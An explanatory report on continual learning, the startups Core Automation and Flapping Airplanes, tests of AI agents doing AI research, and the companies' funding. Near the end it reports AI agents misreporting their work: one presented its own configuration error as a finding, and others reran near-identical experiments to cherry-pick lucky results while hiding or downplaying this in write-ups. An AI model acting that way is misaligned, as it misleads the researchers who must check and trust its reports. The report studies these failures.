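A developer can, however, use the time saved to train a larger model on less text. According to the scaling formula of Besiroglu and colleagues, a developer starting from the compute-optimal split between model size and text could use 10% more compute to train a model about 1.8 times as large, which could reach the same loss with about 1.6 times less text. Doubling the useful work from each chip would allow about a threefold cut in text. The first cut is surprisingly large for such a small gain in speed, but the larger model takes more compute to run, and the formula still limits the total cut to about sevenfold.

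The software could matter more for the research itself. Sara Hooker argued in *The Hardware Lottery* (2020) that ideas in AI often succeed because they suit the available chips and software, whether or not they are the best ideas. Predictive coding may have been held back in this way, because it needs many rounds of small calculations, and delays between kernels could make it look worse than it is. A team that can quickly write efficient software for an unusual learning rule can test it more fairly and at a larger scale. That would be a good reason for the company's chip work, though the company has not given it as one.

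The software will have plenty of competition as a product. The coding-tool company Cursor has built a megakernel for training its own models on racks of 72 Nvidia chips, because communication between chips had become the main limit on speed. Barber says another company, Hyperstition, generates fast kernels for many kinds of models, and asks whether AI agents could soon optimise this code directly, without the compilers programmers now use. If they can, a 10% advantage may not last long.

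## Core Automation and models that keep learning after release

The main problem Core Automation wants to solve is that a language model stops learning when its developer releases it, which faster chips would not fix. The company also aims to cut training data a hundredfold, develop new learning algorithms and build a successor to the transformer. By early December 2026 it appeared to have published no paper, model or benchmark result on any of this work, so outsiders can judge the plan only by other researchers' progress on the same problems.

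### Why Tworek left OpenAI

Jerry Tworek announced on January 5, 2026 that he was leaving OpenAI, according to Core Memory's *He Left OpenAI To Think Bigger*. In nearly seven years there, he helped build GPT-4, ChatGPT and the company's first coding models, and his last role was running the team behind its reasoning models. In a message to his team, quoted in The Decoder's *OpenAI loses top AI researcher Jerry Tworek after seven years*, he said he wanted to explore "types of research that are hard to do at OpenAI."

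He has since given reasons besides the company's attention to user growth. In an interview summarised by The Decoder, he said that teams at the large laboratories have fixed responsibilities, which makes it hard to run a project that involves several teams. He also thinks very high pay makes researchers cautious, because they don't want to lose their jobs over a risky idea. High pay could also make researchers bolder, since someone who has already earned a fortune has less need to keep the job.

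Tworek once expected reinforcement learning to lead directly to AGI. He now thinks AGI also requires continual learning and the ability to take in more than text, though he still expects AGI by 2029. In a podcast quoted by The Decoder, he called AI training a "fundamentally fragile process" and said he wants models that can get themselves unstuck. The mathematical proofs of 2026 weaken part of this complaint. Within one long run, a model can try an approach, fail and try another, because a record of the failures stays in its input. But the run doesn't change the model's parameters, so the next project benefits only from what the model or its users wrote down.

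Core Automation has hired from Google DeepMind and Anthropic, according to Axios. The Decoder reported at the launch that the team has expertise in frontier models, systems engineering and optimization, which is the study of rules for changing a model's parameters. That mix suits continual learning, where the hard parts are finding a safe update rule and running it on a large model without using too much compute. Tworek has said that deep learning research "is done", an odd claim from a company that wants new learning algorithms, unless he means research that refines current methods. The company also plans to automate its own research.

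### Why developers freeze released models

Developers freeze a model's parameters partly to save money. When thousands of users share one copy, a chip can fetch each parameter once for all of them. Dwarkesh Podcast's *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning* estimates that a model like DeepSeek-V3 runs efficiently only when it is generating more than 2,400 texts at once. Serving one person from a private copy might take over 100 times as much computing power per token. A large company could run its own copy efficiently if its employees and AI agents kept 2,400 conversations going at once.

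The alternative is one shared copy that learns from everyone, but then a falsehood or a trade secret that one user typed in could appear in another user's answers. Freezing a model also means that customers use the same parameters the developer tested before release.

Some products already use models that keep learning after release. In September 2025, the coding-tool company Cursor described how it kept retraining Tab, a model that suggests a programmer's next edit, on whether users accepted its suggestions. Releasing a version and collecting data on it took about two hours. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions and had a 28% higher acceptance rate. But Tab was handling over 400 million requests a day, which gave Cursor abundant feedback on one narrow skill. A model used in an insurance company's claims department would get far less.

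### How new training undoes old training

Suppose a model predicts ferry fares from two inputs:

fare = w₁ × passengers + w₂ × cars

Both parameters start at zero. In Task A's only example, a passenger with one car pays $20. The slopes for the two parameters are equal, so gradient descent raises both to 10. In Task B's only example, a passenger on foot pays $4. Without a car, w₂ has no effect on the prediction, so its slope is zero. Training lowers w₁ to 4 and leaves w₂ at 10. The model now predicts the correct fare for the passenger on foot, but it predicts $14 instead of $20 for the passenger with a car.

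The model could have fit both fares exactly with w₁ = 4 and w₂ = 16. It missed this solution because the training loss during task B did not depend on task A. When a model loses much of what it learned on an earlier task this way, researchers call it catastrophic forgetting. *Continual Learning Exam* (2026) traces the finding to 1989, when psychologists trained a small network on sums that add one and then on sums that add two. The network quickly lost the ability to do the first set.

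Models forget earlier training mostly because of the order in which they see data. Pretraining mixes text about ferries, law and chemistry in every batch, so each update reflects all of them. A model that keeps learning after release sees data in whatever order the work arrives, which might mean a month of only insurance claims.

### Networks that stop learning

A network can also lose the ability to learn anything new. Many networks contain units that output zero whenever their input is negative, for example:

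output = max(0, 2x − 10)

If every x that reaches this unit lies between 0 and 4, the output is always zero. A small change to the 2 or the 10 leaves it at zero, so both slopes are zero and gradient descent can't change either number. The unit stays dead unless something else changes its inputs. Training on one task after another can leave a network with more and more dead units. The network's parameters also tend to grow in magnitude, so a step of a given size has less effect.

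Shibhansh Dohare, Rich Sutton and colleagues measured the damage in a 2024 paper in *Nature*. They gave a network a long series of tasks, each requiring it to tell two kinds of photograph apart. Accuracy on the new task fell from 89% early in the series to 77% on the 2,000th, about the same as a simple linear model. Networks kept learning when trained with the team's remedy, continual backpropagation, which tracks how useful each unit is and occasionally resets a few of the least useful to random values.

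Sutton has since co-founded a company, Oak Lab, to build agents that learn continuously. In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, he calls catastrophic forgetting "totally curable" with the ideas behind continual backpropagation. The photograph experiment doesn't support that claim, because it measured how well the network learned each new pair, not whether it remembered the old ones. Resetting idle units probably harms old knowledge little, but it doesn't stop gradient descent from overwriting the useful units.

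This problem, called loss of plasticity, has been less urgent for language models than forgetting. A developer who retrained a model on one new task a month would need 167 years to get through 2,000 tasks, but a model that changed after every day's work would reach that number in under six years.

### Mixing old data back in

The most reliable cure for forgetting is replay, training on some old examples along with the new ones. If the ferry model is trained on task A again after task B, both parameters rise by 3, and training on task B again brings w₁ back down to 4. The model's price for a passenger with a car is then $17 instead of $14. Repeating both tasks raises it to $18.50, and each further repetition halves the remaining error until w₂ is close to 16.

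Adam Ibrahim, Benjamin Thérien and colleagues tested replay on language models in 2024. They trained models on one large dataset, then on a second, and raised the step size again at the start of the second stage. Using 5% old text in the second stage was enough when both datasets were mostly English, and they used 25% when the second was German. In both cases, models with 405 million parameters matched those retrained from scratch on all the data. The same was true at 10 billion parameters in the English case.

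This saves a lot of compute. If ten equal batches of text arrive over several years, a developer who retrains from scratch each time processes 55 batches in total, while one who uses 5% replay processes between 10 and 11. But the new batches in this experiment contained hundreds of billions of tokens, so the result applies to updating a model every few months rather than after a conversation. Replay also requires the old data, and a business that adapts someone else's open model usually has the parameters but not the training text.

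### Protecting some of the parameters

Another approach needs no old examples. In 2017, James Kirkpatrick and colleagues at DeepMind published elastic weight consolidation, which adds a penalty to the loss for the new task:

loss = loss on task B + (λ/2) × sum of F × (θ − θ_A)²

θ_A is the value a parameter had after task A, F estimates how much task A depended on it, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Unimportant parameters can move freely, while important ones behave as if a spring were pulling them back. The method helped one network learn ten Atari games in turn, although it did not play them as well as ten separate networks.

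The ferry model shows why the results fall short. Both parameters mattered equally for task A, so a spring pulls each towards 10. If the spring on w₁ is as strong as the pull of the new example, w₁ settles at 7. The model then outputs fares of $7 for the foot passenger and $17 for the passenger with a car, both of which are wrong. The errors arise because the penalty treats each parameter separately, although task A depended only on their sum.

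Orthogonal gradient descent, a method from 2019, takes account of this by allowing only changes that preserve the old answers. Here it would lower w₁ by 6 and raise w₂ by 6, which gets both fares right. But each old answer further limits which changes are allowed. After learning two fares, a model with two parameters can't change without altering at least one of them, so it could not learn a discount for a second car. A language model has billions of parameters but also an enormous number of old answers to preserve, and nobody has a complete list of them.

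Developers more often freeze the whole model and train a small add-on, called an adapter. A typical table of parameters in a language model might have 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, or 16.8 million numbers. The adapter is the product of two thin tables, 4,096 by 8 and 8 by 4,096, which together contain 65,536 numbers. Training changes only these numbers, 0.4% as many as in the original table. In 2024, Dan Biderman and colleagues found that a model trained with this kind of adapter forgets less than one trained in full, but also learns less.

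Choosing which parameters to change can work better than just changing few of them. In *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2025), Jessy Lin and colleagues gave a model of about a billion parameters a large bank of memory slots, of which each token uses only a few. To teach the model new facts, they changed only the slots that the new text used far more than ordinary text does. Scores on an older set of questions fell by 11%, compared with 71% when they taught the same facts with an adapter and 89% with full training.

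Biderman and Lin now run a startup, Engram, which aims to put a team's knowledge directly into a model's parameters, according to Sequoia Capital's *Memory and Continual Learning*. They imagine everyone having a model that is always training. Sparse slots and adapters might make that affordable, because customers could share most of the parameters and the chip would fetch only a small part for each one.

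A network can also grow as it learns. NC State (2026) describes a method that searches for the best way to handle each new task, which can mean reusing, adapting or skipping each existing part of the network, or adding a new one. This protects old knowledge well, but a model that had to learn thousands of small tasks a year could not keep adding parts for all of them.

### Training on the text as it arrives

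Test-time training changes some of a model's parameters while the model is in use. The model treats its input as unlabeled training text, predicts each token, and takes gradient steps to reduce its prediction errors before continuing.

Arnuv Tandon, Karan Dalal and colleagues took this furthest in *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context* (December 2025). Their model can look directly at only a limited stretch of recent text. It has to store anything earlier in its parameters, which it does by using gradient steps to change part of the last quarter of its layers as it reads. The researchers also used pretraining to find starting parameters that would make these steps most useful, because an ordinary model's parameters are good for making predictions but not necessarily a good starting point for learning.

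With 3 billion parameters and 164 billion training tokens, the model made as much use of longer inputs as a standard transformer did. It was also 2.7 times faster at 128,000 tokens, since it didn't have to look back over the whole input. But it was much worse at finding a particular detail in a long text, because compressing text into parameters keeps the gist but loses details such as reference numbers, which are what matter in many jobs.

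In standard test-time training, the changes to the model disappear when the text ends. *Continual Learning Exam* points out that test-time training counts as continual learning only if the model keeps useful changes for later work. Keeping them brings back the problem of forgetting.

### Layers that learn at different speeds

Google's Nested Learning, which Ali Behrouz and colleagues published in 2025, deals with both problems by updating different parts of a model at different rates. One block might change every few dozen tokens, the next every few thousand and another every few million. If the ferry's departure changes to one o'clock, the fast block can store the new time almost at once, while the slow block, which stores what ferries are and how timetables work, hardly changes. A mistaken update in the fast block does limited damage because updates from newer text soon replace it.

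The work Google announced is probably the closest published work to what Core Automation describes. In the announcement, reposted by Lifeboat Foundation, Google argues that researchers have wrongly treated a network's architecture and its training rule as separate. Tworek also wants to change both.

The researchers tested the idea in a model called Hope. With 1.3 billion parameters and 100 billion training tokens, it averaged about 57% on language and reasoning benchmarks, compared with 52% for a transformer. Titans, an earlier Google design that also updates a memory as it reads, scored just under 57%, so the extra speeds added little on these tests. The tests mostly measure what a model learned in pretraining, and they provide almost no evidence about whether it could learn on the job for six months without forgetting what it already knew.

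Nested Learning also leaves open how knowledge should move from fast blocks to slow ones. Sleep seems to help with this in people. Behrouz's later work is on an AI version of sleep that consolidates memories, according to a podcast description on Poddtoppen.

### Notes instead of learning

Today's products avoid all of this by saving information as text. When a user tells an agent about the new ferry time, the agent can save "departure moved to 1 p.m." in a file, and the software adds that line to the prompt in later conversations. Agents also save short programs they can run again and instructions for recurring tasks.

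A note works after one example, it can't damage anything else the model knows, and a user can read, correct or delete it. *CORE* (2026) shows how quickly an agent can improve by storing insights from its own attempts. With ten training problems for each of four kinds of puzzle, average accuracy on new problems rose from 44.5% to 71.2% after 350 attempts. None of the competing methods matched this, even with 4,000 attempts. A further 1,750 attempts raised the agent's accuracy only to 71.7%, so it seems to have learned the useful tricks early and gained little from more experience.

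Results are weaker on harder tests. *Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) gives agents a series of related problems in each of six fields. In one series, an agent answers 40 questions about a database. The table names are unhelpful, and electronics prices are in cents while other prices are in dollars. The agent gets credit for using few queries, so it should improve over time if it remembers these quirks. Halfway through, the researchers rename the tables and change some of the formats.

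They ran each system twice, with and without memory of the earlier problems, and calculated:

gain = (score with memory − score without) ÷ (maximum score − score without)

A system that scores 40 out of 100 without memory and 55 with it has a gain of 25%. The highest gain in the study was 25.4%, from leaving the whole history in the prompt. The table compares that method with a notepad that the model writes for itself.

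| Model | Gain with the whole history | Gain with a notepad |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25.4% | 18.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 20.1% | 7.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.2% | 9.4% |

Asawa and colleagues conclude that the plain history beats systems built to manage memory, but their figures are more mixed. The notepad beat the plain history with Gemini, and a memory tool called Mem0 matched it with GPT-5.4 at the same cost. More worryingly, agents often held on to early, mistaken beliefs after feedback showed their answers were wrong. Stored notes can make this worse, because the agent rereads its old mistake at the start of every problem.

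*Continual Learning Exam* tests newer models on office work. Each of its 120 tasks, drawn from 89 professional roles, has five assignments, with later ones building on earlier ones, and an agent must pass each assignment to reach the next. The models' parameters stay frozen, but the agents keep their notes. The best system, Claude Code with Opus 5, passed 47.7% of the assignments even with feedback and a second try, and finished all five in 23.3% of tasks.

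Those numbers understate how well the agents did, because an agent that fails the first assignment is also counted as failing the four it never sees. A system that passed 76% of the assignments it reached, without improving or declining along the way, would pass about 47% of all assignments and complete all five in about 25% of the tasks. The main result also isn't compared with the same agents working without notes, so it can't show how much they learned. Researchers have started applying similar tests to AI agents that do machine-learning research, as in *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* (2026).

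Notes can also become too long to fit in a prompt. At 2,000 words an hour, a person who works 230 eight-hour days takes in about 3.7 million words a year, or nearly 5 million tokens. A prompt of a million tokens would hold about two and a half months of that, and the software would have to process it again for every conversation or keep an expensive saved copy. So the agent has to summarise, and the summary may leave out something that turns out to matter months later.

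Some knowledge may be impossible to convey in notes. Dwarkesh Patel argued in Dwarkesh Podcast (2025) that it is hard to get humanlike work out of models that lack continual learning, after spending over a hundred hours building small AI tools for producing his podcast. His 2026 essay compares such a model to a series of students who have never played the saxophone. Each one practises once and leaves notes for the next, but no student plays well on the first try, however good the notes get.

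The comparison is convincing for robots and for anything that depends on fine judgment. It is weaker for office work, because a language model already has relevant skills. It knows how to write a claims letter, for example, so a note only has to record how the company prefers it done. An agent can also save a working program and run it in the next session without having to learn how to write it. Notes fail when the job needs a skill that the model's parameters lack and that nobody can write down.

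### Adaption Labs and changes without training

Adaption Labs wants to build models that adapt continuously without changing their main parameters. Sara Hooker, who wrote *The Hardware Lottery*, founded it with Sudip Roy, a former colleague from the AI company Cohere. *Former Cohere exec Sara Hooker has raised $50 million* (Kahn, 2026) describes two of the methods the company was investigating in February.

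The first keeps a collection of adapters, each trained separately on a small dataset, and picks from them based on the user's question. The second changes the model's probabilities for its next token. For a customer of the ferry company, for example, the software could make "one" more likely than "noon" whenever the model was about to give the departure time. The company calls its approach gradient-free learning, and Hooker hopes it will make careful prompt-writing unnecessary.

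Both methods take little compute and are easy to undo, and neither can cause catastrophic forgetting in the main model. But choosing among existing adapters adds nothing that isn't already in one of them. If a customer's work requires a new skill, someone still has to train a new adapter, probably by gradient descent and on more examples than one customer can easily supply. Hooker's approach would compete more directly with prompts and fine-tuning (further training on a small dataset) than with what Tworek has in mind.

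### Learning from experience that comes once

An employee who is told once that a certain form needs a second signature usually remembers it. Most experience at work comes like this, in small amounts, often without a score, and may not be repeated for months. A model that never forgot anything could still be useless in a job if it needed a thousand examples to learn each rule.

Gradient descent teaches a model little when the only training data is a short text. In *Self-Adapting Language Models* (2025), Adam Zweiger, Jyothish Pari and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on a short passage and then asked it questions without showing it the passage. It answered 33.5% correctly, compared with 32.7% before the training. Accuracy rose to 39.7% when the model first wrote out implications of the passage and trained on those too, and to 47% after reinforcement learning that rewarded it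 for writing more useful study material. But when the model learned several passages in a row, it got worse at answering questions about the earlier ones.

The same model could have easily answered most of these questions if the passage had been in its prompt. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* argues from this contrast that the problem may be closer to a solution than people assume. Models already have excellent memory in both their parameters and their prompts, but they lack a way to move knowledge from one to the other.

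In *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (January 2026), Idan Shenfeld and colleagues tried to build a model that keeps learning, using one model as both teacher and student. The teacher's prompt includes a worked demonstration, while the student's contains only the problem. Training moves the student's predictions towards the teacher's. Because the student trains on its own answers, its parameters don't have to change much, and it forgets less than a model trained to copy the demonstrations directly. One model learned several skills in turn without getting noticeably worse at the earlier ones.

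This is one of the strongest 2026 results for learning that changes a model's parameters, but it is still far from Core Automation's goal. The main experiments used a model with about 7 billion parameters, which learned a few skills from whole datasets of demonstrations. The benchmarks closest to real work have tested leading models only with frozen parameters. Nobody appears to have published evidence that a leading model can change its parameters through months of varied work and get better at the job without getting worse at anything else.

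Reaching Core Automation's target of a hundredfold cut in data would help models learn after release if the cut applied to small amounts of new experience. A skill that now takes 1,000 demonstrations would take ten, which a colleague could provide in an afternoon. But a method could cut pretraining from 20 trillion tokens to 200 billion without learning any better from ten examples, because the model can still see the same idea in thousands of different sentences during pretraining.

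A large saving in pretraining might make continual learning less necessary. If a training run takes 90 days and the new method needs a hundredth of the data at the same compute per token, the run would take less than a day. The developer could then retrain the whole model every day on the old text plus the latest day's experience, and the model wouldn't forget earlier material because every run would include it. But one customer's day might add only 20,000 tokens to the 200 billion already in the training set, so the model would still have to learn from something it had seen only once.

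## Core Automation's plan to automate its own research

Nobody yet knows how to make a model learn reliably from something it sees once, so Core Automation will probably have to try many ideas. It wants AI agents to do most of that work. According to The Decoder, the company said at its launch in spring 2026 that it would build "the most automated AI lab in the world", starting by automating its own research. Small teams with capable agents would then do work that used to take whole organisations.

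*Core Automation*, a profile by the investor-research firm Sacra, describes how this should work. A researcher hands a repetitive job, such as setting up an experiment, to an agent. People review what went well and badly and use this to build the next generation of agents, which can take on more. The researchers spend their time on new hypotheses and architecture decisions.

"Most automated" has no agreed meaning, but Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) suggests one way to measure it. It splits the work of a leading AI company into more than sixty tasks and rates each from 0 (AI adds nothing) to 5 (AI does the whole task with little or no human involvement). Core Automation does not appear to have published such ratings, and OpenAI may already be ahead of it. By mid-August, OpenAI's research staff were using 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work, according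 to the company's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (September 2026).

### Testing one new update rule

Suppose the laboratory wants to replace part of gradient descent with a rule that changes a parameter only when its slope has the same sign for all four groups of texts in a batch. For one parameter, the slopes are −1, −2, −3 and +10. Their average is +1, so gradient descent lowers the parameter, even though raising it would reduce the loss on three of the four groups. The new rule leaves it unchanged. The hope is that changes that help every group reflect general patterns, since a change that helps only one may just be memorisation.

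An agent starts by searching the literature. A good search should find a very similar rule that Giambattista Parascandolo and colleagues published in 2020, and a person can quickly check whether the two rules really are similar.

Next, someone has to decide what to test, such as whether three groups out of four should be enough or whether the rule should apply only late in training. Agents can list dozens of variations in minutes, but they are worse at picking good ones. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes tests of models on some of Epoch AI's own work. The models could suggest promising research directions but struggled to turn them into experiments that someone could run. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports a second round of tests, in which models reused existing ideas and relied on their first attempts. None of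 the six models met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees.

Agents are much better at writing the training code, launching the runs and watching for problems. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) estimates that the company's agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved code for serving models to users. A successor to the transformer would need a lot of serving code, unlike an update rule, which needs none.

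Then someone has to judge the result. Say the baseline has a loss of 3.370 and the new rule gets 3.362. Two runs of the same method also differ a little, because they start from different random parameters. If the standard deviation between runs is 0.005, the best of ten runs of a useless method will look about 0.008 better than its average, which is as large as the improvement here. So a fair test compares the new rule's average over several runs with the average for a well-tuned baseline.

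Agents can miss much more obvious errors than this. In one of Epoch AI's tests, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra set an output limit so low that 22% of runs could not return an answer. Hong and colleagues report that the agent then presented these failures as a key finding about the models it was testing.

The last decision is whether to drop the rule, adjust it or run a larger test. People at OpenAI still make such decisions, and very little of what its agents write is high-level planning.

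### How much research agents can finish

OpenAI estimates that in October its agents completed, without human help, 46% of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the estimate rose from 13% to 35%, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026).

These percentages cover only the work that researchers chose to give to agents, which presumably leaves out much of what they thought an agent would get wrong. In the September report, an AI classifier judged whether each task had succeeded, and OpenAI excluded tasks with an uncertain outcome. But researchers gave agents longer and higher-level tasks as the year went on, so easier assignments probably don't explain the increase.

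Some evidence suggests that models can choose experiments well. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) gave models eight research problems. The model designed each experiment and interpreted the result, while a separate agent wrote the code so that coding skill would not affect the comparison. Anthropic's Opus 5.5 matched the best human expert with 2.3 times less compute, or about 17 hours on an H100 for every 40 the expert needed. It also cost about a thirtieth as much per run as the experts did.

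The uncertainty is large, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37, and the trend depends on the measure. Since December 2025 the models' compute advantage has doubled about every three months, but their final scores have doubled only every 14.6 months, with no acceleration. Both trends could be right if scores level off as an experimenter uses more compute, because matching a slightly better score would then take much more compute. The models also started with a problem that someone else had chosen.

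Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, ran a test closer to what Core Automation needs. They asked GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Fable 5 to invent a method for training a model after pretraining, and gave each 3,000 GPU-hours. They compared the results with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, a method in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. A human team had published that method too recently for either model to know about it.

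Fable 5 did not improve on the baseline. Sol achieved 35% of the human method's gain by a generous estimate, but its method slowed training. Owen and Bye put the figure at 15% after adjusting for the slowdown and excluding gains that came from rerunning experiments. Even that 15% seems to have come from methods Sol had already learned.

Both models also reran nearly identical experiments and benefited from the lucky ones, which is the same mistake as taking the best of ten runs. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" but mentioned them only in passing in its write-up, and Sol left them out of its own.

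Newer models whose training data probably included the human paper also fell short. Fable 5.1 tried to implement the paper's method but abandoned the attempt after several failed experiments, so a lack of ideas was not the only problem.

The comparison is a little harsh, because Owen and Bye chose a paper that had already succeeded, and many human teams with 3,000 GPU-hours would also have failed to match it. The misleading write-ups are a more serious problem for an automated laboratory, because a person has to check work that looks finished.

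*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) tested agents on the central questions of two unpublished papers, which avoids choosing only published successes. The agents worked for six days with thousands of dollars' worth of compute, and the two papers' authors graded the results. The agents did all the engineering without help but made no substantial progress on either question. Two papers are a small sample, but the result fits the argument in *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* that tests with easily checked answers cover only a narrow part of research.

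Tworek seems to see the same difficulty. At an event in summer 2026, he argued that as agents produce more ideas than people can inspect, the bottleneck moves from generating ideas to verifying them, according to AGI House's *Jerry Tworek & Core Automation*. "There is no way to outsource your understanding," he said. His view is sensible, but it implies a limit on how far his laboratory can automate its research.

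### Algorithms that AI has discovered

AI has had clearer successes at finding algorithms when a program can score every attempt. In Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, announced in 2025, language models propose changes to a piece of code, an automatic test scores each version, and the best ones become starting points for further changes. AlphaEvolve sped up a matrix calculation used to train Google's Gemini models by 23%, which cut total training time by 1%. It also found a scheduling rule that recovers an average of 0.7% of Google's worldwide computing capacity.

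Sacra calls Google DeepMind a threat to Core Automation's central idea because AlphaEvolve already uses AI to speed up AI research. Small percentage gains also favour companies with the most chips. A 0.7% gain is equivalent to 7,000 extra chips for a company with a million, but only seven for a startup with a thousand. Neither of these gains reduces the data a model needs.

Automated search has also found a new update rule. In 2023, Xiangning Chen and colleagues at Google published Lion, which came from a search that repeatedly altered small programs and kept those that trained models well. Lion keeps a running average of each parameter's recent slopes, blends in the latest one and uses only the sign of the result. A parameter with a blended slope of 0.001 moves as far as one with a blended slope of 5. On a large collection of images, Lion needed as little as a fifth of the compute used by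 standard training. On language models, it did about as well as the standard rule or somewhat better.

This is encouraging for Core Automation, since a search with no understanding of learning found a rule that people had missed. But the large gain on images did not carry over to text, and gains on text often shrink as models grow. In 2025, Kaiyue Wen and colleagues at Stanford compared ten alternative rules with a carefully tuned standard one. The best made training 1.4 times as fast for models with 100 million parameters, but only 1.1 times as fast for models with 1.2 billion.

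### Whether automation favours a small laboratory

In principle, agents could let twenty researchers do the work of hundreds. Sacra says that if Core Automation can run more experiments per researcher than its larger rivals, it could find better algorithms sooner, then use them to automate more of its research. The agents themselves are affordable. OpenAI says its median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day in October, at list prices. Twenty people using that much on 250 working days would cost $12 million a year. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) gives a figure of $23,000 a day for the heaviest users, which would raise the cost to $115 million a year.

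But Core Automation's rivals use agents too, and they have stronger models that they haven't released. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) gives some idea of how much a better model helps. METR randomly assigned people to use either Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6 and gave them eight hours to make a training script run faster. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. This was a pilot on a single, easily scored task. But unless Core Automation has a very good model of its own, it will have to rent agents from competitors who can keep their best ones for themselves.

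The feedback loop also gets weaker unless agents take over the work that people still do. For example, one test of an update rule might take a researcher ten days: eight for reading, coding and looking after runs, and two for choosing the idea and judging the result. Agents that do the first part ten times as fast would cut the total to 2.8 days, but doubling their speed again would only cut it to 2.4. OpenAI expects the same effect in its own research, with the tasks that are hardest to automate taking up more of people's time.

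Compute is an even harder limit. Agents can make small tests very easy to set up, but they can't reduce the compute a large training run needs. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter per token. At 40% of its rated speed, an H100 could train a model with 100 million parameters on 2 billion tokens in about 50 minutes. Training a 70-billion-parameter model on 1.4 trillion tokens would take about 408,000 H100-hours, or 490,000 times as long.

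Small tests also produce many false positives. Suppose agents try 1,000 ideas, of which ten really help. A test that detects eight of the ten and wrongly passes 5% of the useless ideas would produce about 58 apparent successes, around 50 of them false. Repeating those 58 runs with new random parameters would take about two days on one chip and remove nearly all the false ones, but it would not show which of the remaining ideas stop working in a model 700 times larger. The laboratory can test intermediate sizes and extrapolate, but a gain that shrinks as models grow, like those Wen and colleagues measured, could still look good until late in the process.

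Core Automation has one advantage here, because it is looking for a much larger effect. Telling a 1.1-fold gain from luck takes many careful runs, but a hundredfold saving in data should be obvious even in a small model. A small laboratory could find such an effect before it could afford to test whether it holds at full scale, and the finding would help it raise money for that test.

A small laboratory can also abandon the transformer more easily. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have years of software, tuning and customer products that depend on it, so a new architecture would have to outperform a highly refined one before they had much reason to switch. Core Automation has no product to protect, which is probably the best reason to think a small company could make progress first. But this advantage depends partly on larger companies being unwilling to pursue new architectures. Google published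 Nested Learning and could put more people and chips behind it at any time.

Agents may help least when a laboratory moves away from transformers. Most of the recent language-model code and research they could learn from concerns transformers, and the Epoch AI tests suggest that agents tend to reuse what they know. They would still be useful for coding and running experiments on an unfamiliar design, but Core Automation would need people to notice when an agent had changed it back into a familiar one without saying so.

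Flapping Airplanes is relying from the start on people it hires for their unusual ideas. Coming up with such ideas is the part of research where the evidence for agents is weakest, but people's advantage over agents may not last. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, find that the abilities most relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure, so outsiders could be slow to notice when agents catch up.

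The two companies' approaches differ less than their publicity suggests. Core Automation has hired experienced researchers to choose its ideas, and Flapping Airplanes could use agents too, especially for the tedious job of tuning baselines.

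## What each company has raised, from whom and at what price

The two companies differ much more in funding than in research plans. In January 2026, Core Automation was trying to raise roughly three to six times what Flapping Airplanes had just raised. By early December, Flapping Airplanes had raised $1.18 billion and Core Automation a reported $100 million. Core Automation does not appear to have announced the close of a second round.

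| Date (2026) | Company | Raised | Sought | Reportedly under discussion | Valuation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | Flapping Airplanes | $180 million | | | $1.5 billion |
| July | Flapping Airplanes | | | A new round | $5 billion |
| October | Flapping Airplanes | $1 billion | | | $6 billion |
| January | Core Automation | | $500 million to $1 billion | | |
| Spring | Core Automation | $100 million | | | $1 billion |
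| May | Core Automation | | | $300 million to $500 million | About $4 billion |
| August | Core Automation | | Up to $500 million | | |

The January figures for Flapping Airplanes come mainly from a Wall Street Journal article by Kate Clark, which Low (2026) reposted in *Billion-Dollar AI Startups With No Products, No Revenues, Eager Investors*. Harvard Statistics' *Asher Spector Featured in the Wall Street Journal* (2026) repeats both figures, but it is a notice about that article, so it adds no independent evidence. Garfinkle (2026) also listed the $180 million among the week's deals in Fortune. For October, EconoTimes' *Flapping Airplanes Raises $1 Billion; Bloomberg Reports $6 Billion Valuation* (2026) attributes the $1 billion to the company's own announcement and the valuation to Bloomberg.

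GV, Sequoia, Index Ventures and Menlo Ventures invested in January. GV says it and Sequoia led the "initial funding rounds" and Index took part, but Index says it was a co-leader. The accounts may differ because GV is describing more than one round. Jeff Dean, the chief scientist at Google DeepMind, invested his own money, and Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, became an adviser. Index and Lux Capital led the October round, in which Sequoia, GV and Kleiner Perkins also invested. Stanciuc lists Nvidia as an investor too.

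Less is known about Core Automation's funding. The Decoder's *AI money keeps flowing as Deepseek plans record raise*, citing The Information, reports a $100 million round that included Nvidia and a target of about $4 billion a few weeks later. Sacra names Spark Capital and Accel as the other investors and gives the size of the round under discussion in May.

Axios learned of the August fundraising from a filing with the US Securities and Exchange Commission. Startups usually report private share sales on a short notice called Form D, which is due within 15 days of the first sale. It includes the amount the company hopes to raise and the amount sold so far, but not the valuation. If Core Automation used this form, at least one investor had probably committed money by August, although companies can also file early. The $500 million ceiling matches the top of the range discussed in May, so this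 may well be the same round. Even if the company raised the full amount, it would have raised $600 million in total, about half as much as Flapping Airplanes has.

### How much of each company the investors bought

A valuation can include the new investment (post-money) or leave it out (pre-money), and press reports often don't specify which. The difference affects how much of the company the investors get:

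share sold = new investment ÷ post-money valuation
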